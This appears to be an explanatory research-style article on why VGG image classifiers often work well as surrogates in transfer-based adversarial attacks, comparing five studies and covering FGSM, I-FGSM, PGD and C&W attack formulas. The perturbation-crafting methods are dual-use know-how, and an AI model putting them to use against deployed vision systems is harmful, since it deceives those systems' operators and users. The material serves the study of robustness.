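# Why VGG networks are often strong surrogates for transfer attacks on image classifiers

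## Transfer attacks and the design of VGG networks

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, although a person sees no change or only faint noise. Computing the alteration normally requires the classifier's internal weights. In a transfer attack, an attacker who lacks those weights computes the alteration on another network, the surrogate, and hopes that the image also fools the classifier under attack, the target. Success depends a good deal on the surrogate, and VGG networks, an old family, have done better in that role than one would expect from their accuracy.

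Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) introduced the VGG family, named after Oxford's Visual Geometry Group, in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*. On ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, VGG-16 correctly labels 71.5% of test images and VGG-19 71.1%. ResNets and DenseNets, two later and deeper families, reach about 75% to 78%. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, found that the two VGG networks were the best surrogates among 18 ImageNet classifiers. Several later studies agree, but others found the reverse. The result is puzzling because one would expect a more accurate network to have more in common with other accurate networks.

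### How the attacks work

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the target, including its weights and gradients. A transfer attacker knows this only about the surrogate. In the threat model of *Defense That Attacks* (2025), the attacker also sends no queries to the target while making the image. In the other black-box attacks that *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes, the attacker searches for a good perturbation by querying the target and observing its output scores or labels.

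Let $x$ be the original image, $x^{adv}$ its adversarial version, $y$ the true label and $f$ the classifier. An untargeted attack succeeds if $f(x^{adv}) \neq y$. A targeted attack succeeds only if $f(x^{adv}) = t$, where $t$ is a wrong label that the attacker chose in advance. Targeted attacks are harder because, on ImageNet, only one of the 999 wrong labels counts as a success.

The altered image also has to stay close to the original. The usual limit is the perturbation budget $\epsilon$, the largest change allowed to any pixel value on a scale of 0 to 255. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) kept most of their experiments to $\epsilon \leq 16$ because people perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all. A budget of 16 is still the common setting.

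The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It starts from the loss $J(x, y)$, a number that rises as the network's confidence in the correct label falls. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ lists how fast the loss rises with each pixel value. For a small perturbation $\eta$, the loss changes by roughly the dot product of $\eta$ and the gradient. If every entry of $\eta$ must lie between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, that product is largest when each entry has the full size $\epsilon$ and the same sign as the matching gradient entry:

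$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

The loss then rises by about $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 entries, so changes too small to notice can add up to a large change in the output.

The linear approximation holds only near $x$, and one big step can overshoot. Kurakin and colleagues therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each one. This is the iterative method, I-FGSM:

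$$x^{adv}_0 = x, \qquad x^{adv}_{N+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big\{x^{adv}_N + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x^{adv}_N, y)\big)\Big\}$$

The clipping function moves any pixel that is more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, or outside the range 0 to 255, back to the nearest allowed value. Their step size $\alpha$ was 1, and at $\epsilon = 16$ their rule gives 20 steps. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $y$ with the chosen label $t$ and the plus sign with a minus, so that the loss for $t$ falls. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a similar method that usually starts from a random point within $\epsilon$ of the original image.

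Taking more attack steps can reduce transfer. Wang and colleagues computed perturbations on a ResNet-50 with a budget of 16. One FGSM step fooled the ResNet-50 on 49.2% of images and VGG-16 on 54.6%. Ten steps of I-FGSM fooled the ResNet-50 on 99.6% but VGG-16 on only 36.5%, probably because repeated steps fit the perturbation to features of the surrogate that other networks do not share. A ranking of surrogates under one attack may therefore not hold under another.

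### How to read a transfer table

Most of the evidence on surrogates comes in tables with one row per surrogate and one column per target. Each cell gives a transfer rate, the share of adversarial images made using the surrogate that the target misclassifies. The numbers below are invented.

| Surrogate | Target A | Target B | Target C | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (99%) | 60% | 50% | 55% |
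| B | 30% | (99%) | 40% | 35% |
| C | 34% | 46% | (98%) | 40% |
| Column mean | 32% | 53% | 45% | |

The means exclude the bracketed cells, where the surrogate and target are the same network and the attack is white-box. Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020) explain in *TREND* that an attacker controls only the surrogate and wants the highest row mean, while a defender controls only the target and wants the lowest column mean. Here network A is both the strongest surrogate and the hardest target.

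Adversarial images can transfer better from one network to another than in the reverse direction. In one experiment in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016), images made on a ResNet-152 fooled GoogLeNet, another network from 2014, 89% of the time, while images made on GoogLeNet fooled the ResNet-152 61% of the time. (The paper's table lists the share of images that the target still classifies correctly, 11% and 39%.) Similarity between networks cannot explain such a gap on its own, because if VGG resembles a ResNet, the ResNet resembles VGG just as much.

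Row means also depend on which targets are in the table. Across the 3,540 ordered pairs of detectors in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), transfer was higher between detectors that shared a backbone network or training data. In a table with three ResNets and one VGG, each ResNet's targets include two other ResNets, while the VGG has no target from its own family, which puts its row mean at a disadvantage. Sometimes the choice of surrogate makes little difference. Among the convolutional networks in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of medical images, attacks on Inception-v3 succeeded 81.2% to 82.4% of the time whatever the surrogate, and attacks on ResNet-50 succeeded 72.0% to 73.5% of the time.

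Studies also use different denominators for the transfer rate. Suppose an attacker perturbs 1,000 images, 800 of them fool the surrogate, and 400 of those also fool the target. Su and colleagues would divide by all 1,000, which gives 40%. Ravikumar and colleagues would divide by the 800 that fooled the surrogate, which gives 50%. They also use only images that both networks classified correctly before the attack. The second method removes some of the penalty for a surrogate that is hard to fool.

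### VGG-16 and VGG-19, layer by layer

A VGG network is a single chain of layers that takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels as input. The convolutional layers slide 3-by-3 filters across their input one pixel at a time, and each filter produces one channel of output. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) follows every convolution and sets negative values to zero. Five max-pooling layers each halve the height and width by keeping only the largest value in every 2-by-2 square.

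| Stage | Input size | VGG-16 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 224 × 224 | 2 convolutions, 64 channels | the same |
| 2 | 112 × 112 | 2 convolutions, 128 channels | the same |
| 3 | 56 × 56 | 3 convolutions, 256 channels | 4 convolutions |
| 4 | 28 × 28 | 3 convolutions, 512 channels | 4 convolutions |
| 5 | 14 × 14 | 3 convolutions, 512 channels | 4 convolutions |
| Classifier | 7 × 7 | fully connected layers of 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 units | the same |

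Each of the five stages ends with max-pooling, and a softmax converts the final layer's 1,000 outputs into class probabilities. VGG-16 and VGG-19 are named for their number of layers with weights. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers and VGG-19 has 16, and both have three fully connected layers.

Simonyan and Zisserman stacked small filters because two 3-by-3 layers in a row cover a 5-by-5 patch of the input and three cover a 7-by-7 patch. With $C$ channels throughout, three such layers need $27C^2$ weights, compared with $49C^2$ for a single 7-by-7 layer, and they apply three ReLUs instead of one. Most of the parameters are in the fully connected layers, however, which have about 124 million of the 138 million parameters in VGG-16 and of the 144 million in VGG-19.

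Deep chains of this kind were hard to train in 2014. The VGG team first trained an 11-layer version from random weights, then used some of its layers to initialize the deeper networks. They also tried an early kind of normalization, saw no gain in accuracy, and left it out of the deeper models.

### Residual blocks, dense blocks and batch normalization

In a chain, each layer sees only the output of the layer before it. If $x_\ell$ is the output of layer $\ell$ and $H_\ell$ is the operation that the layer performs, then

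$$x_\ell = H_\ell(x_{\ell-1})$$

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, found that making such chains deeper eventually raised the error even on the training images. Their solution was the skip connection, a path that carries a block's input past one or more layers and adds it to their output. A ResNet is a stack of these residual blocks:

$$x_\ell = H_\ell(x_{\ell-1}) + x_{\ell-1}$$

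Here $H_\ell$ stands for two or three convolutions. In one dimension, the block's derivative is $H_\ell' + 1$, where the 1 comes from the addition, so part of the gradient travels back towards the image without passing through the block's convolutions.

The DenseNet of Huang, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks*, takes skip connections further. Within a dense block, every layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers, joined side by side and not added:

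$$x_\ell = H_\ell([x_0, x_1, \ldots, x_{\ell-1}])$$

Each layer in a DenseNet block adds only a few new channels, 32 in the common ImageNet versions. In DenseNet-121, the first block starts with 64 channels and has six layers, so it ends with 256. Transition layers between the blocks shrink the feature maps.

ResNets and DenseNets both rely on batch normalization, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) introduced in *Batch Normalization*, a few months after VGG appeared. For each activation $x$, the layer computes

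$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mathrm{E}[x]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[x] + c}}, \qquad y = \gamma \hat{x} + \beta$$

In this formula, $y$ is the layer's output, $c$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and the network learns the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$ during training. The mean and variance come from the current batch of images during training and are fixed afterward, so the trained layer only multiplies each activation by one constant and adds another. In a VGG, one could fold those constants into the preceding convolution and get the same outputs and gradients. So if batch normalization affects transfer from a trained VGG, it must do so through the weights learned during training.

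Programmers later added a batch-normalization layer between each convolution and its ReLU in the original network, plain VGG, to make VGG-BN. Papers do not always distinguish the two. For example, the "VGG19" that *Skip Connections Matter* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) attacks is the version with batch normalization.

The difference between plain VGG and VGG-BN can be large. Ravikumar and colleagues trained 11-layer versions of both on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and measured transfer between copies of the same design that started from different random weights. With stochastic gradient descent, 59% of the PGD images that fooled one copy of plain VGG also fooled another, compared with 83% for VGG-BN. With the Adam optimizer, the figures were 52% and 49%. These results show that training choices can erase a gap between two architectures, but they can't be used to rank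 VGG against other families because they only cover transfer within one design.

### Why the cause is hard to isolate

Comparing a VGG with a ResNet means changing many things at once. The ResNet parameter count and accuracy below are for ResNet-v2-50, a slightly revised version.

| | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers with weights | 19 | 50 |
| Skip connections | none | around every block |
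| Batch normalization | none | after every convolution |
| First convolution | 3 × 3, moves 1 pixel at a time | 7 × 7, moves 2 pixels at a time |
| Shrinking the image | five max-pooling layers | mostly convolutions that move 2 pixels at a time |
| Final layers | three fully connected layers | average pooling, one fully connected layer |
| Parameters | 144 million | 25.7 million |
| Multiply-add operations per image | 19.6 billion | 3.8 billion |
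| Dropout (randomly switching off units in training) | in two layers | none |
| Initial learning rate | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet accuracy | 71.1% | 75.6% |

Cleaner comparisons are possible. He and colleagues also built networks that match their ResNets, including the batch normalization, but lack skip connections. At 18 layers, ImageNet error was almost the same without skip connections (27.94%) as with them (27.88%), so a transfer test on that pair would come close to isolating their effect. At 34 layers the errors were 28.54% and 25.03%, so the networks would differ in accuracy as well. Comparing plain VGG with VGG-BN would similarly test the effect of batch normalization. But many transfer tables, including that of Liu and colleagues, compare pretrained networks from the internet, which differ in most of the ways listed above.

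Researchers have proposed five main explanations for VGG's advantage:

- VGG has no skip connections, so its whole gradient passes through every layer, whereas in a ResNet it splits between two kinds of path, and Wu and colleagues found that changing the balance between them changes how well perturbations transfer.
- VGG's gradient may vary more smoothly around an image, so that a direction which raises the loss at one point goes on raising it further away and on other networks.
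- Batch normalization may lead training towards weights that make a worse surrogate, and plain VGG does without it.
- VGG may rely heavily on surface textures that other networks also use, so that a perturbation which disrupts those textures disrupts the other networks too.
- Depth, accuracy and training may matter more than the design itself: in *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), VGG-16 was a better surrogate against commercial image-recognition services than VGG-11, VGG-13 or VGG-19, which share its basic design.

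## Where VGG transfers best and where it does not

Five studies from 2016 to 2020 compared VGG networks with other families as surrogates. VGG came first, tied for first or was among the best in four, and came last in the fifth. The studies used different VGG versions, budgets and targets, so their disagreement helps narrow down when VGG has an advantage.

### The 18-network comparison

The broadest evidence comes from Su and colleagues, who tested transfer between 18 ImageNet classifiers: the 2012 network AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19, five Inception networks, three ResNets, three DenseNets, three MobileNets (small networks for phones) and NASNet, whose building blocks were designed by a search algorithm. They used each network as the surrogate against the other 17, which gives 306 ordered pairs. They drew 1,000 random images from the ImageNet validation set and dropped those that the surrogate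 already misclassified.

They used four attacks. Two were FGSM and I-FGSM. The third, the C&W attack of Carlini and Wagner, has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest change that works:

$$\min_{x^{adv}} \; \lambda f(x^{adv}, t) + \lVert x^{adv} - x \rVert_2^2, \qquad f(x^{adv}, t) = \max\Big\{\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x^{adv}) - Z_t(x^{adv}),\; -\kappa\Big\}$$

Here $Z_i$ is the network's score for label $i$ before the softmax, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between fooling the network and staying close to the original. The attacker chooses $\kappa$, the margin by which the wrong label $t$ should outscore every other label. A larger margin makes the perturbation bigger and usually more transferable. The fourth attack, EAD-L1, adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute pixel changes.

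VGG-16 and VGG-19 were clearly the best surrogates under all four attacks, both untargeted and targeted. Most other networks transferred well only within their own family. With untargeted I-FGSM, transfer rates were close to 100% among ResNets of different depths and among DenseNets, but often much lower between families. Adversarial images made on VGG-16 often fooled Inception-v2, but those made on Inception-v2 fooled the VGGs much less often. The researchers suspected that VGG's simple design was responsible, and the next sections cover tests of this idea. They also remarked that the most transferable family may vary with the attack, which is hard to reconcile with VGG being the best under all four.

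The I-FGSM heatmaps use large budgets of $\epsilon$ = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The paper defines the C&W attack on pixels between 0 and 1. If I-FGSM uses the same scale, these budgets are about 26, 51 and 76 on the 0 to 255 scale, well above the budgets of 8 and 16 that are usual today.

One can also check the size of the budgets without knowing the scale. Su and colleagues measured the smallest I-FGSM perturbation that made each network output a randomly chosen wrong label. They fitted this line to the networks with the best trade-off between accuracy and robustness:

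$$\text{distortion} = \big[2.9 \ln(1 - \text{accuracy}) + 6.2\big] \times 10^{-2}$$

The formula gives about 0.038 for AlexNet, which has 56.9% accuracy, and about 0.011 for NASNet, which has 82.7%. A white-box attacker therefore needs only about an eighth of a 0.3 budget against AlexNet, the most robust of the 18, and about a 27th of it against NASNet.

Budgets of this size weaken the comparison because large perturbations fool networks even when they are random. When Liu and colleagues added Gaussian noise to 100 images, with a root-mean-square change of 36.5 out of 255 per pixel value, five ImageNet networks misclassified between 33% and 64% of them. I-FGSM with a budget of 76 does not move every pixel by the full 76, but some of its success probably comes from the size of the perturbation alone. The VGG stripes appeared at all three budgets, so VGG's lead does not depend on the largest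 one. Su and colleagues did not report I-FGSM transfer at 8 or 16.

The networks also take images of different sizes. Resizing an adversarial image can destroy much of its effect, so the team cropped the centre of the image when the target's input was smaller and added a white border when it was larger. For a 224-pixel image from VGG, the border fills 44% of the 299-by-299 input that Inception-v3 normally takes. The border could cause errors by itself, which would count as successful transfer. It cannot fully explain VGG's lead, because DenseNets also normally take 224-pixel images and would get the same border. A control with unperturbed, bordered images would show how much the border adds to the measured transfer rate.

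Filtering the images probably put VGG at a slight disadvantage. The team describes removing images that the surrogate misclassified, but not those that the target misclassified. With a more accurate surrogate, more hard images remain, and targets tend to misclassify these even without an attack. About 715 of 1,000 images would remain for VGG-16 and about 827 for NASNet.

### Smaller comparisons that favour VGG

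Liu and colleagues tested VGG-16 in 2016 against three ResNets and GoogLeNet (the first Inception network). They used 100 images that all five networks classified correctly, and kept the average perturbation about the same size for each surrogate, with a root-mean-square change of about 23. Their main attack ran the Adam optimizer for 100 steps to lower the probability of the correct label. They also tried two one-step attacks, FGSM and a "fast gradient" version that moves along the gradient itself rather than its sign.

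The table below converts their figures into mean transfer rates over the four other networks. In the last column, an attack succeeds only if the correct label is missing from the target's five most likely labels.

| Surrogate | Optimization | Fast gradient | FGSM | Optimization, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 84.8% | 85.5% | 81.0% | 70.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.8% | 85.5% | 77.8% | 61.0% |
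| ResNet-101 | 81.8% | 83.5% | 74.3% | 60.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 79.5% | 79.3% | 72.5% | 58.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 67.5% | 78.5% | 62.0% | 38.0% |

VGG-16 ties with ResNet-152 under the first two attacks and leads under FGSM. Its lead is largest in the top-5 column, perhaps because most attacks already succeed by the ordinary measure, which leaves little room for the surrogates to differ. Although VGG-16 has no relative among its targets, its optimization-based images fooled ResNet-50 more often (83%) than images from ResNet-152 (82%) or ResNet-101 (79%). With 100 images, each percentage point is one image, so gaps this small could be chance, and the ten-point lead in the top-5 column is better evidence.

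In *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Petrov and Hospedales (2019) compared VGG-16 and VGG-19 with Inception-v3, Xception and Inception-ResNet-v2, and their results also favour VGG. They used 496 images, from five classes, that all five networks labelled correctly with at least 98% confidence. On each surrogate they ran deliberately strong attacks (FGSM, I-FGSM with 100 steps, and C&W), then clipped the results to a series of budgets from 0 to 150 and rounded every pixel to a whole number, as an ordinary image file requires.

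Attacks from both VGGs transferred better than those from all three Inception-type networks, whichever attack was used. Every network received images of 224 by 224 pixels, so cropping and borders did not affect the comparison. Petrov and Hospedales did not test ResNets or DenseNets, so their result does not show how VGGs compare with either.

They also averaged the outputs of VGG-16 and VGG-19 and attacked the pair as one surrogate. Under I-FGSM, the pair was the best surrogate at small budgets but did relatively worse against the Inception targets at larger ones. They attribute this to the attack converging quickly and no longer changing the image enough to use the larger budget. A surrogate's rank can therefore depend on the budget, even when the attack stays the same.

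### Strong surrogates or easy targets?

Ravikumar and colleagues used a perturbation limit of 8/255, which is closer to current practice, and 40 steps of PGD. They trained their own networks, including ResNets of several depths and 11- and 19-layer VGGs with and without batch normalization, and averaged the results over five random seeds. On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, images made on VGGs fooled ResNets more often than images made on ResNets fooled VGGs. On ImageNet, they found this pattern only "to certain extent", and transfer rates were much lower throughout.

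They concluded that attackers should prefer VGGs as surrogates and that defenders should avoid ResNets as targets. But the asymmetry between the two families does not by itself support both halves of that advice. Suppose, as a rough model, that the transfer rate from surrogate $s$ to target $t$ is a sum:

$$T(s,t) = m + a_s + b_t + c_{st}$$

The constant $m$ is the average rate, $a_s$ is the strength of the surrogate, $b_t$ is how easily the target is fooled, and $c_{st}$ is a bonus for similarity, which is the same in both directions. For a VGG ($V$) and a ResNet ($R$), the difference between the two directions is

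$$T(V,R) - T(R,V) = (a_V - a_R) + (b_R - b_V)$$

The similarity bonus cancels, but the other two terms remain. VGG could be a strong surrogate, or ResNet an easy target, or both.

The rest of the CIFAR-10 results suggest that easy targets explain at least part of it. ResNets were the most vulnerable targets whichever family the attack came from, including other ResNets. Between copies of ResNet-18 that differed only in their random seed, 90% of the successful images transferred, compared with the 59% for plain VGG-11. The row means also favour VGG slightly, because a VGG's targets include one more ResNet than a ResNet's targets do. However, the team reports that VGG's row means were consistently high across datasets, as one would expect of a strong surrogate.

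To separate the two terms, one needs a target from a third family. If $D$ is such a target, then

$$T(V,D) - T(R,D) = (a_V - a_R) + (c_{VD} - c_{RD})$$

The target's own weakness has dropped out, and what remains is the difference in surrogate strength plus any difference in similarity to $D$.

Liu and colleagues tested VGG-16 and three ResNets as surrogates against GoogLeNet, which belongs to neither family. With the optimization-based attack, images made on VGG-16 fooled GoogLeNet 95% of the time, compared with 89% for ResNet-152, 88% for ResNet-101 and 82% for ResNet-50. VGG-16 also transferred best to GoogLeNet under both one-step attacks. This is some evidence that plain VGG is a strong surrogate, although GoogLeNet and VGG-16 are both from 2014 and may resemble each other.

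In the same data, comparing VGG-16 and ResNet-152 only with each other understates VGG-16's strength as a surrogate, because VGG-16 was also the easier target. Images made on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-152 78% of the time, and images made on ResNet-152 fooled VGG-16 81% of the time, which makes VGG-16 look like the slightly weaker surrogate. But images made on GoogLeNet fooled VGG-16 81% of the time and ResNet-152 only 61%.

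### The result that goes the other way

*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) found that VGG was the weakest surrogate of the three families it compared. The experiment used two ResNets, two DenseNets and two VGG-BNs from PyTorch's library of pre-trained networks, and 5,000 ImageNet images that all the tested networks classified correctly. The perturbation budget was 15 out of 255. The table gives the results for I-FGSM with five steps of size 5, and the last column is the mean over the four targets outside the surrogate's own family.

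| Surrogate | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 | VGG-13-BN | VGG-16-BN | DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-161 | Other families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | – | 43.4% | 58.0% | 51.7% | 49.2% | 35.8% | 48.7% |
| ResNet-101 | 57.2% | – | 41.6% | 40.0% | 46.9% | 43.2% | 42.9% |
| VGG-13-BN | 26.8% | 10.8% | – | 90.7% | 15.9% | 11.7% | 16.3% |
| VGG-16-BN | 26.1% | 11.1% | 91.1% | – | 16.8% | 13.2% | 16.8% |
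| DenseNet-121 | 63.8% | 50.7% | 58.7% | 57.8% | – | 73.6% | 57.8% |
| DenseNet-161 | 56.3% | 54.6% | 56.0% | 55.9% | 78.5% | – | 55.7% |

Both VGG-BNs transferred worse than every other surrogate to every ResNet and DenseNet target. For example, VGG-16-BN fooled DenseNet-121 on 16.8% of images, while ResNet-18 fooled it on 49.2% and ResNet-101 on 46.9%, a gap far too large to be noise.

Adversarial examples made on ResNet-101 fooled VGG-16-BN 40.0% of the time, while those made on VGG-16-BN fooled ResNet-101 only 11.1% of the time. When both models were used as surrogates against DenseNet-121, the success rate was 30 percentage points higher with ResNet-101. When DenseNet-121 was the surrogate, VGG-16-BN was only 7 points easier to fool than ResNet-101. Most of the asymmetry therefore comes from VGG-BN being a poor surrogate.

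The attack worked well between the two VGG-BNs, but its perturbations transferred poorly to other architectures, and repeating the gradient step made this worse. Switching from FGSM to I-FGSM raised the transfer rate between the two VGG-BNs from about 60% to 91%, but lowered it in all eight cases where a VGG-BN attacked a ResNet or a DenseNet. For example, VGG-16-BN's success rate against ResNet-18 fell from 35.2% to 26.1%. For the ResNet and DenseNet surrogates, I-FGSM beat FGSM on every target.

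Two of the researchers, Wu and Zhu (2020), print the same table in a later revision of the work, *Towards Understanding and Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. They tested more networks than they show and report that the findings were consistent across them.

### The five studies side by side

Perturbation budgets are given on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. The budgets for Su and colleagues are based on the assumption that pixel values range from 0 to 1, and the figure for Liu and colleagues is the root-mean-square change, not the maximum.

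| Study | VGG surrogate | Source of weights | Attacks | Budget | Steps | Targets | VGG's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | plain VGG-16 | released Caffe models | optimization, fast gradient, FGSM | about 23 | 100; 1; 1 | three ResNets, GoogLeNet | first or tied for first of 5 |
| Su and colleagues | plain VGG-16, VGG-19 | mostly TensorFlow-Slim | FGSM, I-FGSM, C&W, EAD-L1 | 26, 51, 76 (I-FGSM) | 1 for FGSM, varied for I-FGSM | 17 ImageNet networks | top two of 18 |
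| Wu, Zhu and colleagues | VGG-13-BN, VGG-16-BN | PyTorch | FGSM, I-FGSM | 15 | 1; 5 | ResNets, DenseNets, the other VGG-BN | bottom two of 6 |
| Petrov and Hospedales | plain VGG-16, VGG-19 | Keras | FGSM, I-FGSM, C&W | 0 to 150 | 1; 100; up to 100 | three Inception-type networks, the other VGG | above all three Inception types |
| Ravikumar and colleagues | plain and BN, 11 and 19 layers | their own training | PGD, C&W | 8 (PGD) | 40 (PGD) | mainly ResNets and VGGs | among the best, less clearly on ImageNet |

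VGG ranked at or near the top in all three studies that used only plain VGG, and at the bottom in the one study that used only VGG-BN. Batch normalization is the most obvious explanation, but these studies also differ in most of the other columns of the table, so the alternative explanations are worth checking against the published numbers.

### Differences that do not explain the conflict

The number of attack steps changes the size of the gap between surrogates but not which one is ahead. Iteration hurt VGG-BN's transfer to other families, but the two VGG-BNs were also the weakest surrogates under one-step FGSM. Against DenseNet-121, VGG-16-BN reached 21.1% with FGSM, compared with 33.2% for ResNet-101 and 41.1% for ResNet-18. Plain VGG led under both one-step and many-step attacks in the study by Su and colleagues.

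VGG-16-BN transfers better to targets from its own family. Its mean rises from 16.8% to 31.7% when the other VGG-BN is included among the targets. That is still below the 45.8% that ResNet-101, the weakest of the ResNets and DenseNets, averages over all five targets. VGG does well in Liu and colleagues' table even though the family effect works against it there.

Only Su and colleagues had to crop images or add borders to fit different input sizes. VGG did well without this in the study by Petrov and Hospedales, and the networks used by Liu and colleagues and by Wu, Zhu and colleagues all take 224-pixel images. Cropping and borders may therefore have changed the size of VGG's lead in the 18-network comparison, but they cannot explain the reversal.

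Ravikumar and colleagues leave out attacks that fail on the surrogate when they calculate transfer rates, which can raise the rate considerably for plain VGG. Between copies of VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, PGD fooled the surrogate on an average of 7,039 images, of which 4,123 transferred. C&W fooled the same surrogates on 8,477 images, so PGD must have failed on at least 1,400. If none of those failures fooled the target, counting them would lower the transfer rate from 59% to 49% or less. With VGG-11s trained using the Adam optimizer, PGD fooled the surrogate on only 3,288 of at least 8,277 images, and the same correction lowers the rate from about 52% to 20%. For ResNet-18 trained with stochastic gradient descent, PGD and C&W fooled the surrogate equally often, so the rate stays at 90%.

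This choice therefore makes plain VGG look better in the CIFAR-10 results than the other method would. An attacker who can check each image on the surrogate and discard the failures may prefer the figure that leaves them out, but one who needs a particular image to work would want them counted. The choice cannot explain why Su and colleagues disagree with Wu, Zhu and colleagues, since both groups count every image. Dropping the failures would also help VGG-BN little. Even if the attack had failed on the surrogate for a tenth of the images, VGG-BN's 16.8% would rise only to about 19%.

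### Differences that might

Ravikumar and colleagues included VGGs with and without batch normalization in the same experiment, but their advice covers VGGs as a group. These five studies thus show a pattern across experiments, but none of the experiments isolates the cause. The section on batch normalization compares the two versions directly.

Two networks with the same name can have different pre-trained weights. The VGG-16 of Liu and colleagues labelled 68.3% of validation images correctly, while Su and colleagues report 71.5% for theirs, though differences in image preparation alone could explain that gap. Each library also has its own training recipes for ResNets and DenseNets, and a recipe that makes ResNets better surrogates would lower VGG's rank. None of the five teams compared weights from different libraries on the same architecture, so the effect of the weights on VGG's rank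 is conjecture.

VGG's advantage might shrink at normal perturbation budgets. Liu and colleagues tested plain VGG against ResNets on ImageNet, as did Su and colleagues in their I-FGSM comparison, but both used budgets above 16. For the same comparison at 16 or less, these studies offer only the weaker ImageNet result of Ravikumar and colleagues. Petrov and Hospedales included budgets of 5, 10 and 15, but compared VGG only with Inception-type networks. A smaller budget alone is unlikely to push VGG to last place, though, since it did well on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8.

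Two surrogates with the same per-pixel limit $\epsilon$ can produce perturbations of different sizes, because many pixels may change by less than the limit. In Su and colleagues' version of I-FGSM, each of the $T$ steps has size $\epsilon/T$, so a pixel reaches the limit only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step. A surrogate whose gradients change sign less often would therefore change the image more.

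Ravikumar and colleagues recorded such a difference. On CIFAR-10, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the average Euclidean length of the PGD perturbation was 1.57 for plain VGG-11, 1.51 for VGG-11-BN and 1.41 for ResNet-18, all trained with stochastic gradient descent. The largest length possible at a budget of 8 is about 1.74, the length when all 3,072 pixel values move by the full amount:

$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$$

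Perturbations made on plain VGG used 90% of the available length, and those made on ResNet-18 used 81%. Similarly, in one of Liu and colleagues' experiments with very small perturbations, identical optimizer settings produced a root-mean-square change of 1.55 on VGG-16 and 1.21 to 1.27 on the other four networks. Part of VGG's advantage under a fixed budget may therefore come from its larger perturbations. These studies did not test how this difference in size affects transfer, but it is unlikely to explain all of VGG's advantage, because VGG-16 still did well when Liu and colleagues matched the surrogates on root-mean-square change.

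Batch normalization and the source of the weights are the hardest of these to separate, because the only study in which VGG came last used VGG-BN with PyTorch's weights. PyTorch also distributes plain VGG-13 and VGG-16. Adding those two to the experiment of Wu, Zhu and colleagues, with the same images, targets and budget, would show whether plain VGG beats the ResNets there too.

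## Targeted attacks, newer attacks and transformer targets

The comparisons so far mostly used attacks that aim for any wrong label, perturb one image at a time and change its pixels directly. The targets were all convolutional networks. VGG's rank as a surrogate depends on several of these conditions.

### Targeted attacks

A targeted attack usually lowers the cross-entropy loss $-\log p_t$, where $p_t$ is the probability that the surrogate gives to the chosen label $t$. If $z_t$ is the surrogate's score for $t$ before the softmax, the derivative is

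$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_t)}{\partial z_t} = p_t - 1$$

Once the surrogate is confident in $t$, the derivative is close to zero and the attack stops improving. *On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) replaced this loss with the logit loss, $-z_t$, whose derivative is always $-1$. The paper also ran the attack for 300 steps, because targeted transfer kept improving long after the 20 or fewer steps used in earlier studies.

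The experiment used 1,000 ImageNet images and a perturbation budget of 16. The attack also used momentum, random resizing and gradient smoothing, three common ways to improve transfer. The table shows the share of all images that the target model gave the chosen label.

| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | – | 72.5% | 62.7% | 9.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 43.7% | – | 38.7% | 7.6% |
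| VGG-16 | 11.2% | 13.2% | – | 0.9% |
| Inception-v3 | 2.9% | 5.3% | 3.7% | – |

VGG-16 is a much weaker surrogate than ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, even against the same target. Against DenseNet-121, for example, attacks from VGG-16 succeed on 13.2% of images and attacks from ResNet-50 on 72.5%. With the cross-entropy loss, attacks from VGG-16 almost never succeed (0.6% against ResNet-50 and 0.1% against DenseNet-121) and do worse than those from Inception-v3. Zhao and colleagues suggest that skip connections help the ResNet and the DenseNet, which the next section examines.

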